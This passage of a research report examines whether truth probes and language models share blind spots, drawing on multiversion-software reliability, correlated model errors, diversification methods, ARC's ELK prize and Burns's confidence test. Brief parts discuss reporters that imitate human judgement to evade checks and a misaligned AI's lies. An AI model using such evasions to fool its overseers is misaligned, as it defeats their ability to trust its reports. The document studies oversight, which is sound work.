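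The gap is far larger in one hypothetical case, where a program fails on average on one in 5,000 inputs, but a few inputs cause failures in up to a tenth of all programmers' versions. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one version. Because some inputs are harder than others, the vote is only about 100 times as reliable, and reaching a failure rate of one in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of five.

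The same reasoning applies to truth features if we replace the programmers with all the candidates that a kind of search might return from different random starts, layers or datasets. The difficulty θ(x) is then the share of these candidates that mislabel question x. If a search draws m candidates independently, the expected share of questions that all m mislabel is the mean of θ(x)^m over the questions. The table shows three cases in which a candidate mislabels 6% of questions on average.

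| How difficulty varies | Two candidates all wrong | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question misleads 6% of candidates | 0.36% | 0.02% | less than one in a trillion |
| A tenth of questions mislead half the candidates, the rest 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.01% |
| A twentieth of questions mislead every candidate, the rest 1.05% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the middle row, hard questions cause many silent errors when there are few candidates, but adding more helps because one eventually gets each question right. In the last row, adding more doesn't help because no candidate gets the hard questions right. If every feature a search returned tracked human belief, each human misconception would have a difficulty of 1, however many candidates it returned.

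Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over random draws. Two particular versions can still have errors that never overlap, so a team can't work out how much its candidates' errors overlap from the way it found them.

### When deliberately different methods help

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or different kinds of training. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that a program from each fails together becomes:

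P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than two versions that fail independently.

Suppose half of all questions are about law and half about chemistry. Method A produces candidates that err on 10% of the law questions and 2% of the chemistry questions, and method B does the reverse. Every candidate is wrong on 6% of questions overall. Two candidates from the same method are both wrong on 0.52% of questions, while two from different methods are both wrong on 0.2%. If the two candidates' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.36%.

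The gain disappears for a misconception that defeats both methods. If both are certain to fail on another 5% of questions, the joint failure rate rises by five points, far more than the fraction of a point saved on law and chemistry. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who developed a formal model of correlated failures, concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably do little to reduce them. Changing the layer or the random start of a probe search looks similarly minor. Whether a change of dataset is minor depends on whether the new data contain questions that people get wrong.

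Later steps can also make candidates more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) considers versions that start out independent and are then tested, with programmers fixing the faults that the tests reveal. If both versions go through the same tests, they keep the faults that those tests miss, so on average they fail together more often than if each had its own tests. A shared mistake in the instructions makes every version fail on the inputs it concerns. Mislabelled training examples would do the same to a set of probes trained on them.

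Even so, Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are hard to create and easy to run, it is better to run all of them on every version than to use separate tests. Verified questions that people get wrong are scarce, while running a probe takes almost no compute, so a team would probably do best to try every candidate on every such question it has.

Popov and Littlewood also analysed testing that relies on disagreement alone, in which programmers run the versions side by side, investigate each mismatch and repair the version that was wrong. If versions that fail together always give identical outputs, as they must on true/false questions, this testing never fixes a shared failure. If people used every flag to correct the three 94%-accurate candidates with the 5-point shared blind spot, each candidate's accuracy would rise to 95% and the flag would stop firing, but the silent-error rate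 would still be 5%. A team that saw its candidates improve and their disagreements vanish could think the system had become safe.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different companies are a modern counterpart to the 27 programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

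For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the second leaderboard, where each question has four options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the first, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

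Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for these factors. On the four-option leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points and a shared company about 7. So two accurate models from different companies can still make very similar errors, even though such a pair looks the most attractive for a check.

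This measure shows how much extra answer options help expose joint errors. On the four-option questions, comparing the two models' answers would have exposed only about 40% of them. The measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often joint errors occur.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible excess:

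similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises as models become more capable. If this also holds for the features inside models, checking for disagreement may become less effective as people come to depend on it.

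Similarity also distorts how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

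Yes/no forecasts provide another test because events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. This overstates how much the models' judgement has in common, because each error is the prediction minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. Spiro also compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters on the same website before ChatGPT came out. The correlation was 0.87, which would fit the idea that the models learned human biases from their training text. But it is based on only five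 data points, and the correlation for the period after ChatGPT came out was −0.28.

### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues mainly compare models in pairs. Chen proved that pairwise figures do not determine how often every model in a group is wrong at once, and also counted these joint errors directly. Chen's pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models in June 2026. On 330 competition mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time, and all 67 models were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%).

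A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed one that used every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems the true rate is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1% lies above both predictions. The gap grew with the size of the group, from none for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67, as one would expect if nearly all models fail on some of the same problems.

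The best model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, but on more than two thirds of those, at least one other model was right. Even when all the models are wrong, they may disagree and trigger a flag, because competition problems have many possible wrong answers. The 5.2% is therefore an upper limit on silent errors for this group.

Chen's results depended heavily on the form of the question. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA set, there was none that all 52 models with complete answers got wrong. Chen then gave models 79 of the questions without the answer options and used five language models to judge the replies. This time there were 10 questions (12.7%) that every model got wrong, compared with none of the 79 in the multiple-choice version. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The subject matter was the same, so the options must have hidden shared failures by letting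 some models recognise or guess the answer.

### A vote and a flag on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows why guessing matters and why a disagreement flag should not be judged by the results of a vote. The benchmark tested 15 models, without Internet access, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored only 0.843 because weaker models outvoted better ones, often with the same wrong answer. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

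Manrique and colleagues concluded that gains in reliability must come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus. This seems right for voting, which works only if the correct answer is the most popular one. But a flag needs only one candidate to give the correct answer. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. They split on the other 205, so at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The table shows what different rules would have done.

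| Rule | Questions left for people | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the best model's answer | 0 | 29 |
| Accept the majority's answer | 0 | 48 |
| Accept only unanimous answers | 205 to 210 | 0 to 5 |

The ranges allow for the possibility that the models disagreed about some of the questions they all got wrong. The flag would have caught at least 24 of the best model's 29 mistakes, but people would have had to examine two thirds of the questions, finding about one of those mistakes for every eight or nine questions. The flag only picks out answers to leave to people. It doesn't improve any answer, because when the models are unanimous, the accepted answer is also the best model's. In the worst case, 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 9.5% if people had accepted the best model's answer to every question.

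Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give a theoretical version of this contrast for true/false questions. They assume that models share a hidden factor, which works like the difficulty of the question, and that every pair of models has the same correlation. Under these assumptions, even the best way to combine the answers of infinitely many models leaves some errors. By their formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.5, the combined error rate can't fall below about 12%. The chance that every model is wrong still falls to zero as the group grows, because a few models will be right on any question. A flag raised whenever models disagree would therefore eventually catch all the errors, but by then it would fire on almost every question.

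The 98.4% coverage figure alone doesn't measure how much the models knew, because 15 models picking one of four options at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The models were clearly not all guessing, since all 15 answered 95 questions correctly. But no model was right on 5 questions, and only one to three were right on another 22. Fifteen guessers would average 3.75 right answers per question, so the group did worse than the average for random guessing on these 27 questions, or 8.9% of the total. Some of the correct answers to the 22 questions may have been luck, and a lucky answer that contradicts the other models is no more useful in a disagreement check than a coin flip.

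The five questions that every model got wrong also show how hard it is to recognise a shared misconception. One was about a document that the models had not been given. Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of contested doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid. None of the five clearly shows that all the models had learned the same false belief about the law. When every candidate contradicts the answer key, the question and the key need checking too.

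Manrique and colleagues also found that the four strongest models formed a tight cluster, although each came from a different company. This is limited evidence of shared errors because the study measured how often models chose the same option, and accurate models often agree because they are right. Goel and colleagues' chance-adjusted measure is designed to remove this effect.

### Probes inside one model

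Candidate truth features usually come from a single model, so they share its weights, training data and gaps in knowledge. Different language models also share much of their training text, but each learned from it separately. The errors of probes in one model therefore seem likely to overlap more than the errors of separate models.

Chen's comparison supports this, though it covers written answers, not probes. Errors in repeated answers from one strong model had a correlation of 0.80, while the errors of six different models of similar accuracy had an average correlation of 0.42. If two candidates are each 94% accurate on true/false questions, both would be wrong on 2.7% of questions at a correlation of 0.42 and on 4.9% at 0.80. Even at 0.80, they would disagree on about 2% of questions, which a team might mistake for healthy diversity.

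Unlike repeated answers, two probes in the same model can read different features, and those features can give opposite labels, as the truth probe and the probe for period beliefs would on the aether. Two different models that have both learned a misconception might contain no such pair. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, a feature for what people believe and a feature for what the model has worked out could have a low or even negative covariance, because questions the first gets wrong need not be hard for the second.

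How two probes were built is a poor guide to whether their errors differ. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes that differed only in their random starting weights, yet some followed Alice's answers on company texts and others did not. Most of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested gave higher scores to obedient wrong answers, even though the probes were trained on very different material.

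Neither experiment counted how often every probe in a set was wrong on the same verified question. We can't estimate that rate from the counts for programs and language models, because the share of questions that every candidate gets wrong depends on which features a model has and which of them a search returns.

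## Can a search find a candidate that departs from human belief?

Training probes on different material, or starting from different random weights, does not ensure that their errors differ. Some methods instead reward a new candidate for differing from those the search has already found.

### Perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores

Burns's search for uncorrelated features can fail if it only looks for a direction at right angles to the first one found, because features in perpendicular directions can still be correlated. Suppose a model records in two places whether people believe a statement, so that believed statements have the coordinates (+1, +1) and disbelieved ones (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, yet they give every statement the same label, including misconceptions.

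Real models spread information about truth over more than one direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the directions their probes found for "true" and for "false", which would be exact opposites if a single axis held all that information. For their better probe, the pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 is the maximum.

A stricter rule requires the new probe's scores to be uncorrelated with the first probe's. After subtracting the average activations, a probe with weights w gives the activations x the score w·x. The covariance between two probes' scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between activations. The condition for right angles, w₁ᵀw₂ = 0, does not include Σ, so it can hold even when the scores are correlated. In the example, every entry of Σ is 1 if half the statements are believed, so the only direction whose scores are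 uncorrelated with the first probe's is (1, −1). Every statement scores 0 along that direction, so the search would correctly find nothing new.

Now suppose that the model represents truth as well as belief. Let T be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let B be +1 or −1 according to what people believe. If half the statements are true and people are wrong about 5% of each kind, the correlation between T and B is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A rule that demands uncorrelated scores therefore rejects T itself, but it accepts the part of T that B does not predict:

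R = T − 0.9B

Where people are right, B equals T and R = 0.1T. Where they are wrong, B equals −T and R = 1.9T. The sign of R is correct on every question, but R is small where people are right. If the activations add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, R correctly labels only 63% of the questions people get right, but nearly all of those they get wrong. A team that tested candidates on questions people can answer would probably discard R. The team could avoid this by adding some of the belief score back, because R + cB has the same sign as T for any c between 0 and 1.9.

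This doesn't depend on the exact form of R. When a score is uncorrelated with B, the total of score × T over the questions people get right equals the total over those they get wrong. So a candidate that favours the right answer overall on questions people get right must also favour it overall on those they get wrong. This holds only for the questions on which the team measured the correlation, and if people are right about all of those, both totals are zero. The search also has to distinguish R from the many properties unrelated to belief, such as tense or topic.

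### Training classifiers to disagree

Another approach compares labels on chosen examples. Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*, pointed out that two classifiers with perfect scores on labelled data may still disagree on new examples, and that we can detect this without labels. Their method trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled data.

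Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, studied cases in which a misleading feature matches the labels perfectly. In their running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both get every label right, but they differ on a photograph of a cow in the desert.

Their network has one shared body and several small output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

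- each head's error on the labelled photographs
- λ₁ × the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled photographs
- λ₂ × the gap between the proportions of labels each head gives to the unlabelled photographs and the proportions the researchers expect

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, the animal head's answer reveals nothing about the background head's, and the mutual information is 0 bits. For two identical heads it is 1 bit.

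Lee and colleagues penalised mutual information between the heads' answers instead of simply rewarding disagreement. A head that reversed another's answers on the unlabelled photographs would disagree every time while using the same feature. The mutual information would still be 1 bit, because each head's answers could be predicted exactly from the other's. The third term stops a head from labelling every unlabelled photograph a cow.

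The second stage asks people to label the photographs on which the heads disagree most, then uses those labels to choose one head. One labeled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough. This would be a mistake for questions that people get wrong, because their labels would select the human-belief head and discard the one that departs from it. A disagreement flag skips this stage and keeps both heads.

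In one test, the labelled photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two models independently and applied the same selection stage, they reached 36.0%, so ordinary variation between training runs had produced almost no useful variety.

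The number of heads also matters. In collages of four images that each predicted the label, four heads recovered most of the features better than two heads did, but the best of the four scored only 53.4% on the hardest feature, where guessing gives 50%. Truth could be similarly hard to recover if the model represents it less prominently than human belief.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the classifiers one at a time. The first learns in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second must fit the same labelled data while paying a penalty for agreement on each unlabelled example:

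penalty = −log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the same answer, such as "cow". If p₁ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1.

This provably works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label perfectly in the labelled data, and the unlabelled examples contain all the other combinations. If the first classifier uses only colour, the second learns to use only shape. In an experiment with coloured digits, ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy once colour stopped predicting the digit, and the new method gave 90.2%. On tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. The method gave no clear gain on photographs of household objects.

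Using such disagreement as a warning is an older idea. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an ensemble trained to agree on ordinary images and disagree on randomly altered ones. It also suggests using the ensemble only to reject doubtful inputs and passing the rest to a stronger classifier. That would suit truth features as well, since a candidate too inaccurate to supply answers may still be useful when it disagrees with the others.

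### Copies and arbitrary dissent

If a search puts too little pressure on its candidates to differ, it returns near-duplicates. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied image models that adjust to new conditions without labels by making their own predictions more confident, much as the confidence loss does in contrast-consistent search. Five runs that differed only in their random seed reached almost the same loss, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so the loss could not be used to pick the best run. Running several copies of the model and combining their predictions helped, but copies adapted independently tended to drift towards similar solutions. Adding a term that pushed them apart improved accuracy further, and the overall method beat earlier ones by 1 to 4 percentage points.

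If the pressure is too strong, or measures the wrong thing, the search returns a candidate that departs from human belief for no good reason. Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled questions, people are right about 950 of them, and the first candidate is a human-belief feature. Half of that candidate's labels are "true", and its errors are split equally between true and false statements. The table compares four possible second candidates.

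| Second candidate | Flag fires on | Human errors caught | Mutual information with human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0 questions | 0 of 50 | 1 bit |
| Always right | 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.71 bits |
| Coin | 500 | about 25 of 50 | 0 bits |
| Exact reverse of the first | 1,000 | 50 of 50 | 1 bit |

Minimising mutual information with human belief favours a candidate that labels statements by coin flip, and minimising agreement with human belief favours one that always says the opposite of what people believe. Neither objective favours the candidate that is always right, because people are right too often for a truthful candidate to disagree with them much.

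Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They measured the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule happens to be right. The method of Pagliardini and colleagues worked best when this share was 0, and that of Lee and colleagues when it was 0.5. At other values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods fall to chance accuracy as the share approaches 1, and in the table it is 0.95.

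Benoit and colleagues also proved that for any set of n yes/no questions, there are 2n − 1 classifiers that are each right at most half the time, and any two of them agree on at most half the questions. Variety alone is therefore little evidence of accuracy. It also makes a flag that marks any disagreement fire on most questions. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, of which 20 agree if the candidates split evenly on a question and all 45 agree if they are unanimous. If a share u of questions is unanimous, at least 20 + 25u pairs agree on average. If every pair agrees on at most half the questions, this average is at most 22.5, so u is at most 10% and the flag fires on at least 90% of questions.

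These methods can still work because a candidate must also be easy for the classifier to learn, and no useful feature of a model assigns labels at random. But a linear probe with 8,192 weights can fit any labels on up to 8,192 points, unless the points line up in special ways, so it could disagree with human belief arbitrarily on 1,000 questions. The team would need many more questions, or a probe restricted to the few dimensions along which activations mainly vary. It could also check whether probes fitted on separate halves of the questions disagree with human belief on the same new questions. If they do, the disagreement reflects something in the model, though not necessarily truth.

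Pagliardini and colleagues warn of another shortcut. If the unlabelled examples are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the second classifier can learn to disagree only on the unlabelled ones. Open research questions read very differently from school facts, so a candidate could follow human belief on text that looks easy and reverse it on text that looks hard. A linear probe may be able to capture such a conditional reversal. In Jayabahu's experiments, probes read off an answer that matched the truth for allies and reversed it for rivals.

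Choosing the unlabelled questions is therefore as important as choosing the objective. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that a model that has learned a misleading feature can be confidently wrong where that feature fails, so selecting questions the model is unsure about would miss the ones that matter. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set. That is convenient for image classifiers, but a truth search that uses only questions people answer correctly includes no misconceptions on which a candidate could depart from human belief.

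Adding candidates did not fix the methods' poor results in tests by Benoit and colleagues. In one test, the best classifier reached 57.1% accuracy whether there were two, three, four or five candidates. Changing the network's design and earlier training made far more difference, often 10 to 20 percentage points. This suggests that, for truth features, the features a model already represents matter more than how strongly the search favors variety.

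### Ensembles of probes put to the test

Canavan and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas on language models, because they pool the scores of many probes. They built datasets around three difficulties: a prominent feature other than truth, training examples that are nearly all correct or nearly all safe, and questions with no correct answer.

The tests of the first difficulty used political statements, school mathematics problems, and comments from a news site that people had rated for toxicity and sexual explicitness. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a claim that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Extra punctuation in a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered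 it by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched the toxicity ratings about as well as the explicitness ratings, or better.

For the second difficulty, they used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only a probe fitted to labelled comparisons of numbers exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. For the third, they mixed mathematics with political opinions, and the methods gave both similarly extreme scores.

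Each ensemble combined either random directions or principal components. The principal components were computed from the differences between the activations for the "true" and "false" versions of each prompt. The first component is the direction along which these differences vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones, and its scores are uncorrelated with theirs on the training data. Finding directions this way is the simplest form of the search that Burns had in mind.

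Canavan and colleagues weighted the directions in two ways. In consensus weighting, they added the probes one by one, giving each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the running total on more than half the examples and −1 otherwise. The other method gave more weight to probes that did well on labelled comparisons of numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those comparisons received about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

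On the political statements, the ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose labels matched the facts better than they matched the politics. This gives some support for looking beyond the most prominent direction, but no ensemble was reliable across all the datasets. Rescaling the probes so that none dominated worsened the results with the professor's answer.

This test averaged the directions, so it doesn't settle whether a flag for disagreement would work. An average can be wrong even when one member is right, so coverage may have held in some cases where the ensemble failed. But comparing all 256 directions in the larger ensembles would flag nearly every question, because uncorrelated directions agree only about half the time. A team would first have to cut the list to a few candidates, and could lose the right one.

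The professor's answer was also unusually easy for a decorrelated search to separate from truth. Because the researchers chose it at random, it was right half the time and uncorrelated with correctness. Real expert opinion is right far more often, which leaves a much smaller part of truth uncorrelated with it.

### Reporters that see only part of the model

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the SmartVault problem, offered prizes for ways to get a direct translator instead of a human simulator. Its *ELK prize results* sort 197 proposals into families and give a counterexample to each family.

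One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary between plans with identical footage, because a human simulator gives the same answers for all of them. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the footage. Its answers vary but, like the coin in the table, give no information about the diamond beyond what the footage shows.

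Another family gives each reporter a random subset of the system's activations. Some subsets might contain enough to translate but too little to simulate a person, so a large collection of reporters would include some translators. But simulating a person may take far fewer activations than translating, in which case nearly every subset that is enough for translation is also enough for simulation.

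To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose translation requires 1,000 particular activations, simulation requires 10 others, and each reporter can read each activation independently with probability q. For even 1% of reporters to be able to read everything translation requires, q¹⁰⁰⁰ must equal 0.01, so q must be about 0.9954. At that value of q, about 95.5% of reporters (0.9954¹⁰) can read everything simulation requires.

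A disagreement flag needs only one translator, so the remaining 4.5% could be valuable. Among 10,000 reporters, about 100 could translate, and four or five of those would be unable to simulate a person. Those few could do well in training only by translating, and they would contradict the other reporters about a fake diamond. But this fails if the system stores the information needed for simulation in several places. With three separate copies, any one of which is enough, only about one subset in a million would allow translation but not simulation. If the 1,000 activations needed for translation include the 10 needed for simulation, no subset would.

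The method is therefore most promising when it takes many activations to compute what people believe. If a language model stores a compact summary of those beliefs, hiding random activations would seldom remove the summary without also removing much of what the model represents about truth.

### Departing from a known human-belief feature

A team could also choose an explicit human-belief feature for a new candidate to depart from. Truth is hard to label on open questions, but researchers can label belief by asking people. A probe fitted to the answers, mistakes included, would be the human-belief feature. The method of Pagliardini and colleagues keeps its first classifier fixed, so this probe could be used as that classifier.

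The probe should follow expert belief. If it followed lay belief, a feature for expert opinion would depart from it on every popular myth, and the search could stop at that feature without finding one that is right where experts are wrong. On the multiplication question, a survey of specialists in September 2026 would have recorded "false", and a search could have used that label without anyone knowing the correct answer.

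The probe also has to measure expert opinion accurately. If experts are wrong about 5% of the questions and the probe is wrong about their opinion on another 5%, about half of an accurate candidate's disagreements with the probe would correct the probe's errors instead of the experts'. Using the survey answers directly avoids this problem on the surveyed questions, but the search still has to tell departures towards the truth from arbitrary ones.

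*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related approach to find unwanted factors, such as a persona, without labels. It looks for a correlation that would be surprising under the original model, assuming that the factor and the task were independent in that model's earlier training text. Human belief and truth are far from independent in ordinary text, so their correlation would not be surprising.

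A search could compare how candidates work internally instead of comparing their labels, but an internal comparison might be evaded. Some entrants in the prize contest proposed penalising reporters that a developer could easily adapt to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could simulate a person through a scrambled computation that is hard to adapt to any other purpose. A linear probe has little room for such scrambling, and scrambling cannot hide agreement between labels. But comparing labels brings back the problem in the table, because a truthful candidate agrees with experts most of the time.

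### Candidates from models trained on different text

Benoit and colleagues suggested giving each candidate its own network design and earlier training. For truth features, this would mean running the search in several models. Directions from different models are not comparable because the models' activation spaces differ, but the flag uses only the labels that each candidate gives to the same statements.

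Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes, but choosing models trained on different text could reduce the overlap. There seems to be no direct test of whether truth probes in such models make mistakes on different questions.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, where a misleading feature predicts the label. A parameter γ measures how much that link varies between environments. If γ is 0, the right feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the variation is rich enough, the right feature can be identified. In one setting, the data required grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data needed. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

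By analogy, models help only if their training texts differ in how belief relates to truth on the question at hand. Medical texts in English and Japanese could differ on many treatments but both blame most ulcers on stress and acid. γ would then be 0 for that misconception, however many languages a team added. Models trained on historical text vary the link between belief and truth for beliefs that people have since corrected. For a belief that every current text shares, a team would need data that the belief had not shaped, such as measurements, program outputs, or records of which ulcer patients recovered after taking antibiotics for something else.

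## Can confidence reveal a misconception that the answers hide?

A probe outputs a probability, but a disagreement check uses only whether that probability is above or below 0.5. Three candidates that give a statement 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 agree, and so do three that give it 0.55, 0.56 and 0.58. Most people would trust the answer from the first three more. A team that cannot find a candidate that departs from human belief could therefore look for statements to which its existing candidates give probabilities near 0.5.

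### Burns's test on questions that nobody can answer

Burns proposed using confidence to tell a human-belief feature from a model-belief feature without needing correct labels. The test uses questions that a very capable model can answer and people cannot. People would say "I don't know", so a human-belief feature should give about 0.5, while the model-belief feature should give a confident "true" or "false".

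Someone replying to Burns online objected that a simulated human may be confident in the cases where the two features disagree. People are often sure when they think they have all the relevant facts, even if someone is deceiving them or they have missed a detail that the model noticed. In the SmartVault, a guard watching good footage of a fake diamond has no doubt that it is real. Burns answered that the team chooses the questions, so it can pick ones on which people clearly have no opinion. The critic agreed that this might work.

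Given Burns's answer, the test can still be used to choose between candidates, but not to catch a particular mistake. The table shows why, using invented scores for a true statement.

| What people think | Human-belief score | Model-belief score | Warning if only human-belief features survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | none needed |
| They know that they don't know | 0.5 | 0.95 | yes |
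| They are evenly divided | about 0.5 | 0.95 | yes |
| They are confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | none |

The bottom row is the shared blind spot. If the list includes a model-belief feature, the ordinary flag fires without using the scores. Otherwise, every score is confidently wrong. The multiplication question belongs in this row because a feature for specialists' opinion would have given "some method grows more slowly than n log n" a low score, not 0.5.

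The test can still show that a list of candidates is poor. If every surviving candidate stays near 0.5 on questions that people know they cannot answer, then either the model doesn't know the answers or the search has missed the feature for the model's own verdict. But a confident candidate may still be the wrong one. A feature for expert opinion is confident about many things that puzzle lay people, so the test needs questions that experts can't answer either. Burns also worried that a feature for what a misaligned AI system (one with harmful goals) would say could be just as confident on hard questions. Burns tentatively suggested looking at where that feature and the model's own verdict differ. If lying takes deliberate computation, the lies should be easier to predict from the misaligned feature than from the honest one.

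Contrast-consistent search already contains a version of Burns's test, because its confidence loss penalises scores near 0.5. Suppose people cannot answer a fifth of the questions used for fitting. A human-belief feature that gives 0.5 on those, and 0.95 or 0.05 on the rest, has an average loss of 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.052. A model-belief feature that is always confident has a loss of 0.0025, so the search would select it. If people are confidently wrong about that fifth instead, both features have a loss of 0.0025. A probe that turns every "I don't know" into a confident "false" would also have a low loss.

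That last possibility is a practical worry, because the methods Canavan and colleagues tested gave political opinions scores about as extreme as those for mathematics. The three-way probes of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, which can output "neither", seem better suited to Burns's test.

### Answers that are more popular than people forecast

Crowds of people can also be confidently wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes were about as confident as people who said no, so giving more weight to confident votes did not correct the majority.

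Their remedy is to ask each person for an answer and also for a forecast of how other people will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people forecast. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate it with these percentages:

- 80% of people say yes, and on average they expect 95% of people to say yes.
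- 20% know about Harrisburg and say no, and they expect 80% to say yes.
- The average forecast for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Yes got 80% of the votes and no got 20%, but the forecast was 92% and 8%. Because no got more votes than forecast, the rule chooses no. The people who know the answer also know that others will get it wrong, while the majority doesn't realise there is a well-informed minority.

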